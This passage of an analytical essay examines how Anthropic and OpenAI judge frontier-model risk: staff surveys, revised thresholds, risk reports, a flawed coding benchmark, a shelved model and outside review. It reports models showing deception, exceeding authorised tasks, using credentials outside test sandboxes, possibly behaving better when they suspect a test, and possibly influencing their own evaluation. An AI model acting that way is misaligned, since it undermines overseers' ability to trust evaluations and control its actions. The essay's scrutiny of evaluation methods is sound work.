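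Critics also saw a conflict of interest. Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6* quotes Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies AI risk and policy, on Anthropic "marking their own homework". Ó hÉigeartaigh didn't expect the model to be dangerous, but he pointed out that only 11 of the 16 employees had given a clear answer at first, and he worried about groupthink and social pressure. An employee who answers yes may delay a product that colleagues have worked on for months.

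One employee did answer yes about Mythos Preview, but by then the policy no longer used the entry-level threshold. The current threshold is met if a model can replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI has plausibly caused the rate of progress to double. Doubling is a demanding condition. In Anthropic's example, if a year's progress normally multiplies the effective scale of AI by nine, a doubled rate would multiply it by 81, because two years' progress would fit into one.

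The second route partly answers METR's objection that AI could speed up research dangerously without fully automating it. But in July 2026 Anthropic added that the threshold has not been crossed if progress stays constant only because AI is making up for a slowdown elsewhere. It conceded that the threshold had been hard to make measurable. Anthropic has good reasons to revise a poor definition, but it is also the company that has to comply with the new one.

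### Written risk reports

Anthropic had tried to make the disputed judgment matter less. In November 2025 it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, whether or not the model had crossed the threshold. It wrote one for Opus 4.6, so even if the staff survey was wrong, the company still had to make its case about unintended goals. This is the best answer to critics of the survey, because Anthropic accepted the threshold's main extra duty even though it denied that the duty applied.

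The current policy extends the practice by requiring Anthropic to publish a risk report every three to six months. Anthropic must describe its models' abilities, how they could cause catastrophe and the safeguards in place, and argue that the benefits justify the remaining risk. In the report on Mythos Preview, for example, Anthropic considers whether a model working inside an organisation could tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions, perhaps by altering the results of safety research.

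A written argument can include evidence that no pass mark would capture, but the reader has to judge whether the argument is sound. The evidence may also depend on the model being tested. Under time pressure, Anthropic's staff used Opus 4.6 to repair the software that tested it and to analyse the results. Anthropic acknowledged that a misaligned model could use such access to influence its own evaluation, but found no evidence of this and considered the risk small.

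### A discarded benchmark and a shelved model

The accuracy account predicts that people who use a score for information will repair it or drop it when it fails. OpenAI did both with SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real software problems. It released the benchmark in August 2024 as a cleaned-up version of an older one and used it partly to track progress under the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recommended that developers switch to another test.

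Progress had slowed, with the best score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, so OpenAI audited the problems that models often failed, about 27.6% of the total. It found that at least 59.4% of these, or about 82 of the 500 problems, had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. A model that solved every problem correctly could therefore score as little as 84%, so the best models may have been much closer to the limit than 80.9% suggests. OpenAI also found that the models' training data included some of the problems and solutions, which could inflate their scores.

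OpenAI lost little by giving up the benchmark, on which a rival was slightly ahead. In the table that Anthropic published that month, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 80.9% and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 80.0%. But the audit gave specific reasons that other companies could check, and the faults were real whatever OpenAI's motive. Epoch AI, an independent research group, labels the benchmark "Flawed" on its page *SWE-bench Verified*. CAISI still included the benchmark in its comparison of DeepSeek V4 a few months later.

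Shelving a model is a far greater sacrifice than dropping a benchmark. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, but Reuters reported on September 28, in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*, that the company had decided against it. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model showed more deception and trouble staying within the tasks users had authorised.

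A company that wanted test scores only for show would probably have found a way to release the model. But OpenAI also had a reputation to protect. In July its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and OpenAI had paused some training for two weeks to improve its security. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) adds that both OpenAI and Anthropic were preparing to sell shares to the public. The decision shows that the tests influenced OpenAI, but not that they were accurate, because nobody can observe how GPT-6.1 Astra behaves with customers unless the company releases it.

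### Models that suspect a test

Alignment tests are useful only if a model behaves in much the same way outside them. In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), the UK AI Security Institute, which does not sell AI products, reports that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

This matters if a model behaves better when it suspects a test. Suppose a model suspects a test in 960 of 1,000 test cases and never misbehaves in those, but misbehaves in 2 of the other 40. Its overall rate of misbehaviour is 0.2%. If it seldom suspects a test in real use, the rate there could be about 5%, and the testers would have only 40 relevant cases to estimate it from.

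Good results are harder to interpret when a model suspects it may be in a test, though it may not believe that it is and might behave the same either way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Mythos 5.2 used files or credentials from outside its test environment in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 39% for Mythos 5. Better training may explain the whole improvement, or the newer model may have been quicker to recognise a test. Anthropic itself said that this suspicion makes real-world behaviour harder to predict.

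Researchers can try to find out whether a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic repeated some of its behavioural tests while suppressing the patterns inside the model that represent being tested. If the behaviour gets worse, the model was probably behaving better because it suspected a test. If nothing changes, the model may be well behaved, or the researchers may have suppressed the wrong patterns. Somebody has to judge which is more likely, so models' awareness of tests gives the companies another reason to rely on experts.

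### Trained judgment and self-interest

The companies now rely partly on what Daston and Galison call trained judgment. Virologists who read a protocol written by a model know from experience what a workable one looks like, and two of them can read it separately and compare their verdicts. Employees who use a model every day can also describe its weaknesses, much as the Gibbses described a brain-wave recording.

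The survey's central question was different because it required a forecast without feedback. Nobody has seen a model replace a researcher at Anthropic, so the employees had no past cases to show them what a model looks like shortly before it does. Kahneman and Klein's conditions give little reason to consider such a forecast skilled. Agreement among the 16 wouldn't make it much more reliable, since colleagues may share the same mistake. The researchers in *TASTE* often disagreed even about proposals they could read in full.

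The companies also differ in attitude from the Gibbses, who recommended the trained eye because they thought it could see things that measurement missed. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that ruling out the research threshold took assessments "more subjective than we would like", and it might well have preferred a good test. It returned to judgment largely because its tests were saturated. That judgment may still be more accurate than any available score, because the scores had stopped distinguishing a model that was a clever assistant from one that could replace staff.

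Accuracy alone doesn't give outsiders a reason to believe the result. A doctor who reads a brain-wave recording usually gains nothing from finding that a patient is healthy, and another doctor can check the same recording. Anthropic benefits commercially from finding that its model is below a threshold, and much of the evidence stays inside the company. Anthropic recognises this problem in its rules for outside reviewers, who may have no financial interest in the company and no close personal relationship with anyone who works there. None of the 16 employees could have met that standard, although they probably knew the model better than any outsider.

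### The companies' reply and outside reviewers

Anthropic's defence is that no better method was available and that it chose caution when it was unsure. In May 2025 it introduced stronger protections against weapons misuse without proof that a model needed them, and it published the weaknesses of its own case on Opus 4.6. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the new policy but was giving his own views, argues in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that people had misunderstood the old one. Anthropic had always been able to revise its commitments, and had warned that it might do so if rivals did not make similar ones.

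This is a fair reply to the claim that Anthropic broke an unconditional promise. It also confirms that the thresholds were a weaker restraint than they looked. An AI company can rewrite its own policy, while a railroad could hold the Corps of Engineers to a ratio that Congress had written into law. Anthropic has added some internal checks. At least 200 employees must receive each complete risk report, staff can report violations anonymously, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust can ask for an outside review.

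METR, an outside reviewer, found the unclear answer behind "0 of 16" and explained why the survey couldn't establish a low risk. It still agreed with Anthropic that the risk of Opus 4.6 causing a catastrophe by automating research was very low, but it based that conclusion on its own tests and on the absence of credible reports, after months of public use, that the model had automated any dangerous field of research. An outsider could accept the conclusion on that evidence without trusting Anthropic's staff.

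Outside reviewers need time, access and the freedom to publish. Mowshowitz complains that outside testers now get only days with a new model before its release. METR had longer, but its review appeared months after the release of Opus 4.6, and Anthropic could veto publication. Anthropic did not use the veto or remove anything, and METR wants future agreements to let the company remove only sensitive information.

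The policy requires an outside review if the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for one, or if a report covers a model that has crossed the automated-research threshold and the report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed that threshold, so unless the trust asks for a review, whether outsiders must check this disputed judgment depends on the judgment itself. Anthropic has already run reviews that the policy didn't require. A fixed schedule would be better, because it would bring in reviewers even when the company is confident and wrong.
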